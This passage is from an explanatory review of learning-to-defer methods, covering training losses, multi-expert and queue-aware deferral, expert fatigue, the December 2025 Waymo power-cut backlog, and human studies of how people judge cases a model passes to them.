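Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 random problems of this type. Joint training beat separate estimates by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only after they changed the loss to ignore the classifier's errors on cases the expert got right. The original loss, which they had proved consistent, did no better than separate estimates. Verma and Nalisnick note that the proof does not hold for the changed loss.

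In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved that, for any family of classifiers, there is some combination of data and expert for which training the classifier first and the policy afterwards, instead of training them together, adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate. Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points to which its classifiers can assign labels in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, so the worst-case loss is at least 25 percentage points. With a VC dimension of 999, this lower bound falls to 0.1 points. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew.

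Mozannar and colleagues found that the softmax and one-vs-all losses can fail where joint training should help most. They generated data that a linear classifier and a linear deferral policy can together handle without error. Training with the softmax loss gave 89.1% accuracy, and training with the one-vs-all loss gave 91.8%. Consistency does not prevent this, because the proof assumes that training can produce any function, and here it can produce only straight boundaries.

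The softmax loss also penalises a classifier for giving up on cases that the expert handles well. Suppose the expert is right and the network's outputs are 0.01 for the true class and 0.98 for deferral. The system will make the correct decision, but the loss is −log 0.01 − log 0.98, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. An even split between the two outputs has a loss of only 1.4. Training therefore keeps pulling the classifier back to the expert's cases. The loss that Mozannar and colleagues propose adds the two outputs before taking the logarithm:

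- −2 log q(true), if the expert was wrong
- −2 log (q(true) + q(defer)), if the expert was right

In the example, this gives −2 log 0.99, or 0.02, so the classifier can ignore the case and add almost nothing to the loss. On the data with a perfect linear pair, the new loss led to 97.9% accuracy. A many-class version of Madras and colleagues' loss reached 99.2%, although Mozannar and colleagues, who report that figure, write that all earlier approaches fail on such data. The result fits Mozannar and Sontag's earlier proof that this older loss favours a perfect pair if one exists. The older loss was unreliable elsewhere, and reached only 55.0% on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, against 79.5% for the new loss.

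Training with the new loss can get stuck at a solution that is not the best, and the 2023 paper does not establish whether the loss is consistent in the ordinary sense. The classifier may also be very poor on the cases it leaves to the expert, which would matter if the expert became unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues therefore suggest adding some of the classifier's ordinary loss on all cases, but this removes the guarantee of finding a perfect pair.

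Without deferral, linear programming can quickly find a line that separates two classes perfectly if one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that learning a linear classifier together with a linear deferral rule is NP-hard. Even if a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm can always find a pair whose error rate is noticeably below 50%, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

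The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only if the policy keeps the case and the classifier says "yes", so the case must lie on the correct side of two straight boundaries. Finding two such boundaries from examples was already known to be hard, and any fast method for deferral would also solve that problem.

For small data sets, a solver can still search directly for the best linear classifier and deferral policy together. On 1,000 training cases for which the lowest possible error was about 7.5%, this search reached an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method. An organisation can also use the search to limit the share of deferred cases. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves guarantees, called H-consistency bounds, that hold for a limited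 family of models. The bounds apply to a family of losses that train the classifier and the policy together.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

Developers often lack the resources to retrain a large model for deferral, or want to change the cost of a consultation later. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) that joint losses can also damage the classifier when consultations have a cost. With a fixed cost c, the softmax loss gives every wrong class a small reward proportional to c.

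Suppose there are 100 possible classes, the true class is certain from the image, and the expert is always wrong. With free consultations, the ideal outputs are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With a consultation cost of c = 0.1, they are 0.10 for the true class and 0.009 for each of the others. The true class still has the largest output, so the loss remains consistent, but the margin is so small that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the classes. In a test on photographs in 100 categories, the classifier's accuracy fell as the cost rose, even on its training images.

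Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train as if consultations were free, estimate the probabilities m and e that the model and the expert are right, and include the consultation cost only when deciding whether to defer. For the lesion above, m is 0.7 and e is 0.9, so the system defers as long as a consultation costs no more than 0.2. An operator can change the cost without retraining. The second remedy is to freeze the classifier and train only the deferral score, with penalties for keeping cases the model gets wrong and for deferring cases on which the expert is costly or wrong.

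The first remedy needs good estimates of both probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues obtain them with a hybrid loss, which uses a softmax for the classes alone and a separate sigmoid for whether the expert will be right. The class outputs then always add up to 1, and the expert's output is itself a probability.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) support this design in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, recommending a softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert. With one expert, no penalty for consulting the expert, and equal weights for the two parts of the loss, their formula is the same as the 2022 hybrid's. Their main contribution is to show how losses that make classes and experts compete for the same outputs go wrong, especially as the number of experts grows.

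Montreuil and colleagues also prove a consistency bound, which limits how far the decisions can be from optimal when the loss is not quite at its minimum. With one expert and equal weights, the extra error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the optimum would require a loss within 0.00005 of its minimum, which is far too strict to be practical.

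If the classifier and the expert's sigmoid use separate networks, this method is the same as making separate estimates and comparing them. On photographs of clothing with artificial specialists, Montreuil and colleagues found that training the two networks together rather than one after the other changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sharing their early layers raised accuracy by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The latest evidence therefore favours a method much closer to separate estimates than to the joint losses of 2020. But this method gives up specialisation, because the classifier's loss counts every case, including those the expert handles. A straight-line classifier in the two-group example would have the same trouble as before.

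The best method for a fixed model also depends on the data. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) train a score that estimates whether a case is more typical of those the model handles well or those the expert handles well. The "expert" in their tests is a second neural network, usually a larger one. On clean data, their method performed about as well as established ones. When the data had wrong labels or rare classes, or the expert was specialised, theirs was usually best or second best. A simpler method, which predicts the difference between the expert's and the model's correctness, beat it in two of these settings but failed badly when the expert specialised in some types of tissue image.

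### Getting by with fewer expert answers

Large data sets usually contain cases and their true answers, but not the expert's answers. Basic joint training can use only the cases the expert has answered. If the developer trains the classifier first, the classifier can learn from all the cases, and only the policy needs the expert's answers. Charusaie and colleagues found that this staged approach was more accurate than joint training on CIFAR-10 when the simulated expert had answered only a small part of the data.

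Mozannar and Sontag had found the opposite when both training images and expert answers were scarce. With 2,000 training images, each with a simulated expert's answer, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate estimates reached 62.3%. They attribute this to separate estimates requiring two trained networks instead of one. So joint training can be the better choice when the whole data set is small, while staged training can be better when only the expert's answers are scarce.

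Another option is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. They trained a model on half the images to predict when this annotator would be wrong, then used its predictions for the 50,000 images without human labels. They also tried joint training in two steps, first on the images without human labels and then on those with them.

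| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on cases the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with predicted expert errors | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint training in two steps | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |
| Annotator alone | 95.2% | 0% | n/a |

The most accurate method also deferred more than twice as many images as separate estimates did. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate but required 28 more consultations per hundred images. At these settings, separate estimates are better if a consultation counts as more than about 0.043 errors. At the skin clinic's figure of 0.05, they would be slightly better.

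A developer can also choose which cases to put to the expert. Charusaie and colleagues adapt active learning to do this. Their algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules for predicting when the expert is wrong, and sends the expert only the cases on which the remaining rules give different predictions. Each answer eliminates some of the rules. The algorithm then uses one of the remaining rules to predict the expert's errors on all the other cases, and trains the classifier and the policy on these predictions.

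Suppose a doctor is always right about lesions below a certain size and always wrong above it. Each question about a lesion in the middle of the range that could contain this cutoff halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. In general, the number of expert answers needed to reach a target error ε grows with log(1/ε) when cases are chosen this way, whereas Charusaie and colleagues' estimate for randomly chosen cases grows roughly with 1/ε². Lowering the target from 10% to 1% therefore takes about twice as many answers instead of about a hundred times as many.

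These savings depend on strong assumptions. One of the candidate rules must describe the expert's errors perfectly, and there must be a classifier and policy that together make no errors. Real experts are inconsistent, and a single careless answer could eliminate the correct rule. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with a single feature and a simulated human. It needed fewer expert answers than the staged and joint methods to reach a similar error.

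### How the methods compare on human answers

Mozannar and colleagues made the broadest comparison for a single expert. The people in their data had labelled images and texts or judged whether defendants would reoffend. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-16H contains photographs in 16 categories with different amounts of added noise.

| Task | Expert | 2023 loss | Softmax | One-vs-all | Separate estimates | Model's confidence only |
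|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | Human | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise | Human | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise | Human | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Hate speech | Human | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Reoffending | Human | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
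| Collapsed lung on X-ray | Human | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Lung opacity on X-ray | Human | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

The last column shows a plain confidence threshold. It had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks with human answers, counting two further noise levels of ImageNet-16H, and was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best method. The 2023 loss came first on three. Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Each ImageNet-16H test used a fifth of the dataset's about 1,200 images, so one percentage point is two or three images.

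Mozannar and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage and found that most methods did best when the model and the human each decided some of the cases, but the best split differed between methods. They recommend that developers try separate estimates first and say that these do better than a confidence threshold. In their own results, separate estimates did better on only three of the nine human tasks.

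Montreuil and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, with five recorded human answers for each image. Their method reached 96.2%, compared with 95.6% to 96.0% for the softmax and one-vs-all methods and their close relatives. The classifier alone reached 89.0%, so on this data set, deferring at all improved the result far more than the choice among these losses did.

Simulated experts make the learned methods look more useful. In the CIFAR-10 row, the expert is perfect on five categories and guesses on the rest, and the 2023 loss beats the confidence threshold by almost five points. Real people's abilities vary less sharply across categories. Mozannar and Sontag's annotators correctly labeled, on average, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, so a policy has much less variation to exploit.

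Most of the research behind these methods still relies on simulation. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the expert in their tests on artificial data, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, hate speech and chest X-rays, and used human answers only for CIFAR-10H. Charusaie and colleagues used no human answers. Even in the tests that used them, annotators had given their answers in advance, on images and texts that no deferral policy had selected for them.

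## What changes when experts are several, busy or tired?

With several experts, the optimal rule hardly changes. Let e_j be the probability that expert j is right on a case, and c_j the cost of consulting that expert. The best expert for the case has the highest e_j − c_j, and the system should defer to that expert if this value is at least as high as the model's own probability of being right. Suppose the skin clinic has a generalist who is right about 90% of lesions on old scars, at a cost of 0.05, and can call in a scar specialist who is right about 94%, at a cost of 0.12. The generalist scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.82. The specialist is the better choice only if an error does more than 1.75 times the usual harm.

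Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) train such a policy by giving the system one extra answer per expert, as Mozannar and Sontag did with a single "defer" class. With ten categories and three experts, the system chooses among thirteen answers. If the classifier is already trained, it counts as one more expert, and the system learns only which expert should get each case.

A loss that works for one expert can fail for two. With one expert and a logarithm, the loss proposed by Mao and colleagues is half the 2023 loss of Mozannar and colleagues. But if there are two experts and both are right at no cost, the term for the true class has a weight of −1. Training could then lower the loss without limit by pushing that class's output towards zero, and a few such cases could outweigh the rest. The proof by Mao and colleagues therefore requires a function that stays between 0 and 1, such as 1 − q in place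 of −log q, where q is the output. With that choice, the loss equals the expected cost of picking an answer at random in proportion to the outputs.

### Most experts have not seen most cases

Training with these losses requires a record of whether each expert was right on each training case, and few data sets contain that. In CIFAR-10H, each of the 2,571 annotators labelled only 200 of the 10,000 images, so 98% of the possible labels are missing. MiceBone, a set of 7,240 microscope images, had 79 professional annotators, but only eight of them labelled every image. For all 79 to do so would have taken about 572,000 labels.

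A developer can predict the experts' missing decisions, as with a single expert. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, describe a three-stage method by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) for approximating them. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing decisions with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

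Bary and colleagues assign cases without training a policy, using conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a list of plausible labels. On a separate set of cases with known answers, the developer measures how unusual the true label is given the model's output, and sets a cutoff so that the list contains the true label in, say, 99% of cases. If the list for a new case has only one label, the model decides. Otherwise, the system sends the case to the expert who has been best at distinguishing between the labels on the list.

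Suppose the list for a photograph is "cat or dog". One expert is right on 97% of all images but only 85% of cats and dogs. Another is right on 90% of all images and 98% of cats and dogs. The system sends the photograph to the second expert. The clinic can add or remove an expert without retraining anything, as long as it has a record of that person's past answers.

On CIFAR-10H, the best version was right on 99.57% of images, compared with 92.39% for the classifier alone and 98.95% for always using the most accurate person who had labelled the image. It also spread the work, sending about four images to each person consulted, compared with 36 when the system sent every uncertain image to the most accurate person available. But the method still deferred 63% of the images to people.

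The method also needs enough data about each expert. These results used all the available data, about 20 answers per person in each category. With around 15, the method was less accurate than the best person, although that person was identified in hindsight. The score also leaves out past answers that are not on the list, so someone who calls half of all cats "deer" could still score 100% at telling cats from dogs.

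### When the team keeps changing

Experts go off shift, leave and improve. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system learn while it works. Each case arrives with a list of the experts available then, and the system either answers or picks someone on the list. Afterwards it receives feedback only on whether that choice was right, and none on what the other experts would have said.

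A system that always chose the expert it rated best would never detect that another had become better. So it sometimes chooses at random, about 10% of the time by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth, and gives more weight to the results of unlikely choices to make up for their rarity. Under some technical assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove a bound on the average excess loss per case, compared with the best fixed policy. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases.

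The random choices include categories as well as experts, so a skin clinic's system would occasionally give a random diagnosis, which no clinic should accept. Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 Reuters news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. The experts' specialities and availability changed during the test, but the system still found experts who were mostly right on the articles it sent them.

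### A day with too many deferrals

The right expert may be too busy to review a case. Suppose a system defers 100 of its 1,000 daily cases to experts who can review 105 a day. Then one day a new camera produces unfamiliar images and the system defers 200 cases, leaving 95 unreviewed. Even if deferrals return to 100 the next day, the backlog shrinks by only five cases a day and takes 19 days to clear. If the experts take cases in order of arrival, no case waits more than a day, but 950 cases in total wait that long.

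The penalty for a deferral now depends on the queue. On an ordinary day, one more deferred case uses spare time and delays nobody. On the day of the surge, it makes the queue one case longer on each of 20 nights, adding 20 days of waiting in total. If the clinic counts a day's delay as 0.01 of an error, this adds 0.20 to the penalty. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and the consultation itself counts as 0.05 of an error. The system would normally defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 90%, but on the day of the surge it should defer only below 70%.

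The clinic could also defer just 5% of cases until the backlog is gone. That takes two days instead of 19, and the model decides about 100 cases that would otherwise have gone to an expert.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and the slow responses sometimes added to the congestion.

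In its report on a March 2026 public hearing, the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its responses, but declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. Neither account includes the number of requests, so it is unclear how far demand exceeded capacity or how many cars stalled as a result.

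In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and not, as far as could be seen, a software failure in the cars. Requesting help in uncertain situations is sensible for one car, but it stops working when the same event causes hundreds of cars to request help in the same hour. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. In the clinic, a waiting case delays the next one only by using up an expert's time, but a waiting car can also block the road.

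Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. It has since started giving the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In the terms used for classifiers, this raises coverage, so there should be fewer requests in the next power cut, but the cars will also cross more junctions without anyone checking. At the hearing, Waymo also described a triage system for deciding which problems its staff should handle first.

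### Policies that take account of the queue

A system can calculate the penalty for congestion and adjust its threshold as the queue changes. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts. It generates 20 answers to each question and uses the share that agree as its confidence. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue.

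The system defers if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the loss from a review plus the expected loss from lengthening the queue. It calculates the queue loss for every possible queue length, working backwards from the last round. If the experts can review every question at once, the queue loss is zero and the rule matches Chow's, so the system defers whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. As the queue grows, the threshold falls. Once the queue is full, the model has to answer every new question, however low its accuracy.

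An artificial test with somewhat different costs shows how much slow experts matter. The model alone was right 67.8% of the time.

| Chance that the expert finishes a review in a given round | Average threshold for deferring | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 57% | 88.6% |
| 100% | 88% | 99.4% |

With the slowest expert, the queue still averaged less than one question because the system accepted more of the model's mistakes. In a separate test on medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues compared their method with policies that ignored the queue. At the 20% review rate, those policies filled the queue to its limit in 41% to 56% of rounds. Their excess loss, measured against a policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start, was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware version.

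The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from the questions it defers. If the first few reviews make the model look more accurate at some level than it is, the system may stop deferring those questions and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. On the medical questions, a version that used the plain average had about 22 times the excess cost.

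These results assume that the experts are always right and that each question is independent of the last. The second assumption fails during a power cut, when the hard cases arrive together. The "expert" answers came from the answer keys rather than from people.

Another way to protect experts' time is to limit how many cases each one gets. Saketos and colleagues summarise a method by Alves and colleagues (2024) that assigns cases to several experts, each with their own limit, using advance estimates of each expert's errors. The method also accounts for some kinds of error being worse than others.

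When each expert can take only a limited number of cases, the system can no longer choose the best expert for each case separately. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one more case. Ana has a 98% chance of being right on the first case and a 95% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the first case, where she is more reliable, and Ben takes the second, the expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. If they swap, it is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Workload limits can keep a queue from forming, but a fixed limit does not adjust to an existing backlog.

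### Tired experts

Workload can also make the experts' answers worse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free exams they correctly judged normal, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. So e in the optimal rule changes during the day, even for identical images.

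If the work tires the expert, each deferral also lowers the value of later ones. A good policy would save the expert's best hours for the cases where the expert's advantage over the model is greatest. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON to do this. They assume that an expert's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, for a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten deferred cases, and drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. They also assume that only deferred cases tire the expert, who recovers only between sessions.

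FALCON treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one and a total across all the choices has to stay within limits. The policy bases each choice on the current image and the number of cases the expert has already taken. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer and a penalty that grows whenever the share of deferred cases leaves a set range. If the AI is meant to handle about 40% of cases itself, for example, that range is 55% to 65%.

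The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, across all levels of coverage on photographs in 100 categories. Each method was trained and tested on the same type of fatigue.

| Simulated fatigue | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In tests on four image datasets with a mixture of fatigue patterns, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best earlier method. When the experts hardly tired, knowing their workload added less than one point.

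All of this fatigue was simulated. Even the test that Zhang and colleagues describe as a real-world human study used no new human answers. They took a published curve for people reading mammograms, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated expert looking at images of colon tissue. The simulated experts also made mistakes at random, however difficult the image was, and every case added the same amount of fatigue.

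Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, so their method needs no formula for fatigue. With each new image, the network receives a signal indicating whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. Mou and colleagues trained it with simulated experts whose accuracy over a session followed that of three real CIFAR-10H annotators. The system's accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer.

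They then replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given, in the original order. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than FALCON's because the mistakes and drift were real, although the annotators had still given their answers in advance.

The recent outcomes mattered less than the design suggests. Without them, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from learning when in a session a particular annotator tended to get worse. The outcomes helped more when the simulated expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added at most 0.58 points for the annotator whose results Mou and colleagues report.

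Mou and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy declined over each working day. The system's AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random image with a given finding above one without it. The pattern of decline came from a study of radiology residents, but the researchers amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

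To use recent outcomes, someone also has to establish whether the expert was right. In cancer screening, that can take months or years, long after the radiologist has recovered from the fatigue. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor staff. And if the system stops deferring because the expert seems tired, it gets no new outcomes and cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it should still defer a case occasionally to check.

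## How well do people judge the cases they are handed?

The optimal rule depends on e, the probability that the expert is right on a given case. Developers estimate e from answers that people gave before any system chose their cases, and most methods assume it stays the same once the system is running. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) states a version of this assumption for the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides when to rely on a model. It assumes that the person's own predictions do not change while working with the AI. Fatigue is one reason to doubt that e stays the same. Experiments with people have tested two others, the information that comes with a deferred case and the mix of cases that a policy sends.

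### Does it matter that a machine chose the case?

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a deferral system on the noisy photographs of ImageNet-16H, using separate estimates of the model's and the human's chance of being right. They then asked 196 people online to label 20 images each. One group knew they were getting images that the system had deferred. A second group got deferred images without knowing that a system had picked them. The third got random images from the whole test set.

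| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Belief in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred images, informed | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred images, not informed | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Knowing about the deferral made no measurable difference to people's accuracy, so the usual assumption held in this test. People were about 17 points more accurate on deferred images than on random ones because the system had deferred images on which it expected them to do better than the model. The model got only 60% of those images right. People and the model together reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the images.

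Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to people's stronger belief in their own ability. But participants reported this belief after labelling the images, and easier images would have raised both their scores and their confidence. Accounting for the belief lowered the estimated gain only from 3.4 to 3.0 images out of 20.

### What to show with a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that the message accompanying a deferred case affects how well people judge it. Their 198 participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 images, all of which the model had deferred. Some images came with a notice of the deferral, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither.

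People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the notice. Seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without the notice.

The reason seems to be that the images that were hard for the model were also hard for people. On images the model got right, most people were already right, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. On images it got wrong, people were split about evenly, and seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. If those two effects held in general, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than 63% of deferred images. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the images so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 57.7% of all the deferred images in the full test set, which is also below 63%.

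Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people spent on each image. Hemmer and colleagues saw no such benefit, and the reason is unclear. A notice may work when it appears on only some images, because it then marks those images as difficult. In Hemmer's informed group, every image people had to label had been deferred. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold across datasets or levels of expertise.

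People's accuracy on the images the model got wrong is more worrying for deferral. Without seeing the model's prediction, they were right on 50.5% of these, about as good as tossing a coin. Individual volunteers had earlier labelled about 96% of a general set of such images correctly, but an average like that doesn't show how well people will do on the few images a model defers.

### A lopsided set of cases

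A deferral policy also changes how often the expert sees each kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three policies: a confidence threshold, a comparison of the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's errors, and a policy trained with the 2023 loss function of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues. Only 3.2% of the training chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When the policies deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of those with a collapsed lung, respectively.

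The researchers then made one class rarer in the training data of three other datasets, retrained the systems, and again deferred 10% of cases. The table shows that class's share of the deferred cases before and after this change.

| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Compared confidence | 2023 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy photographs | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Hate speech | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
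| CIFAR-10H | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A model that has seen few examples of a class tends to be unsure about it, so deferring that class is often the right decision. If collapsed lungs were as rare among the test X-rays as in training, they would make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred images, which would still give the doctor a more even mix than the full stream of patients. The expert's cases become lopsided when a class is rare in the training data but common in use, as with the galaxies, or when the policy over-defers the rare class so strongly that it makes up most of the deferred cases.

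Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided set affects people's judgments by asking participants to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade evenly from the centre, while the others have visible structure such as spiral arms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a set in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Participants knew that an AI had deferred the images, but not how many there were of each type, and they got no feedback. The researchers recruited 300 people and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once.

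| Set of images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the study's other averages. People given either lopsided set did worse on the common class than people given the even set. They did better on the rare class by roughly as much, so the study found no significant overall difference between the sets when it weighted both classes equally. But an expert given a lopsided set mostly sees the common class, where the share of right answers was about ten percentage points lower.

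Psychologists have described two effects that could matter here, and they predict opposite results. One is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely occur, which appears when about 10% or fewer of the images in a visual search contain a target. Researchers have found it in simulated baggage screening and in real mammography, and attribute it to people demanding more evidence before they report a rare target. The prevalence effect predicts more errors on the rare class.

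In the test-taker's effect, people expect a certain mix of answers and adjust their own to fit. The name comes from multiple-choice exams, where a student who has just answered "C" four times in a row may avoid a fifth "C" because it looks unlikely, even if it is right. This effect would lead to more errors on the common class, as happened with the galaxies. In the set that was 90% smooth, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had been as accurate as the people who saw the even set.

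Pesenti and colleagues also report weaker evidence that earlier answers influence later ones. In the lopsided sets, the longer people had been repeating one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched to the other. This did not happen in the even set. However, long runs of one answer are usually runs of the common class, and switches away from the common class are usually wrong, so some of this pattern would appear even without any such influence. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and do not consider it conclusive.

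So the data favour the test-taker's effect, at least for people new to a task. The participants had about ten minutes and no way to learn the true mix. An experienced radiologist knows that most mammograms are normal and would not expect half of them to show cancer, so the prevalence effect may well matter more for experts who have learned what to expect. The researchers also removed unclear images and galaxies seen from the side, so the images were not a typical deferred set.

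Either effect can make a deferral policy choose wrongly. Suppose a developer tests people on an evenly mixed set and finds that they are right on 72% of smooth galaxies. If the model has a 68% chance of being right on a smooth galaxy, the policy defers it. But if the policy defers mostly smooth galaxies, people's accuracy on them may drop to 62%, and the model should have kept the case. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, or building the change in accuracy into the policy. An operator could also add some cases that the model would normally keep, though this would take more of the expert's time.

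### Alone with the hardest cases

In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) object to deferral in general, arguing that it leaves the expert without help on the cases the model passes on, which are typically the hardest. They also fear that experts will trust the model too readily on the cases it keeps, but this concern applies only if an expert reviews those cases.

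How well people judge deferred cases depends on the deferral policy. Bondi and colleagues deferred images when the model's scores fell within a certain range, and many of those images were as hard for people as for the model. Hemmer and colleagues' system also estimated how well people would judge each image, and people did much better on the deferred images than on random ones.

Banerjee and colleagues propose that the model should write guidance for the expert, such as a description of the relevant findings on an X-ray, and leave every decision to the expert. They start with a program that writes X-ray reports. A second model learns from a modest number of ratings to predict how good a decision each text would lead to, and they then train the program further to write texts with higher predicted ratings. The predicted ratings did improve, but this does not show that doctors decide better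 with the guidance. A later method of this kind, *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), improved decisions in a simulated scenario. Guidance also gives up the main saving of deferral, since the expert has to decide every case again. Banerjee and colleagues accept this extra work where the stakes are high.

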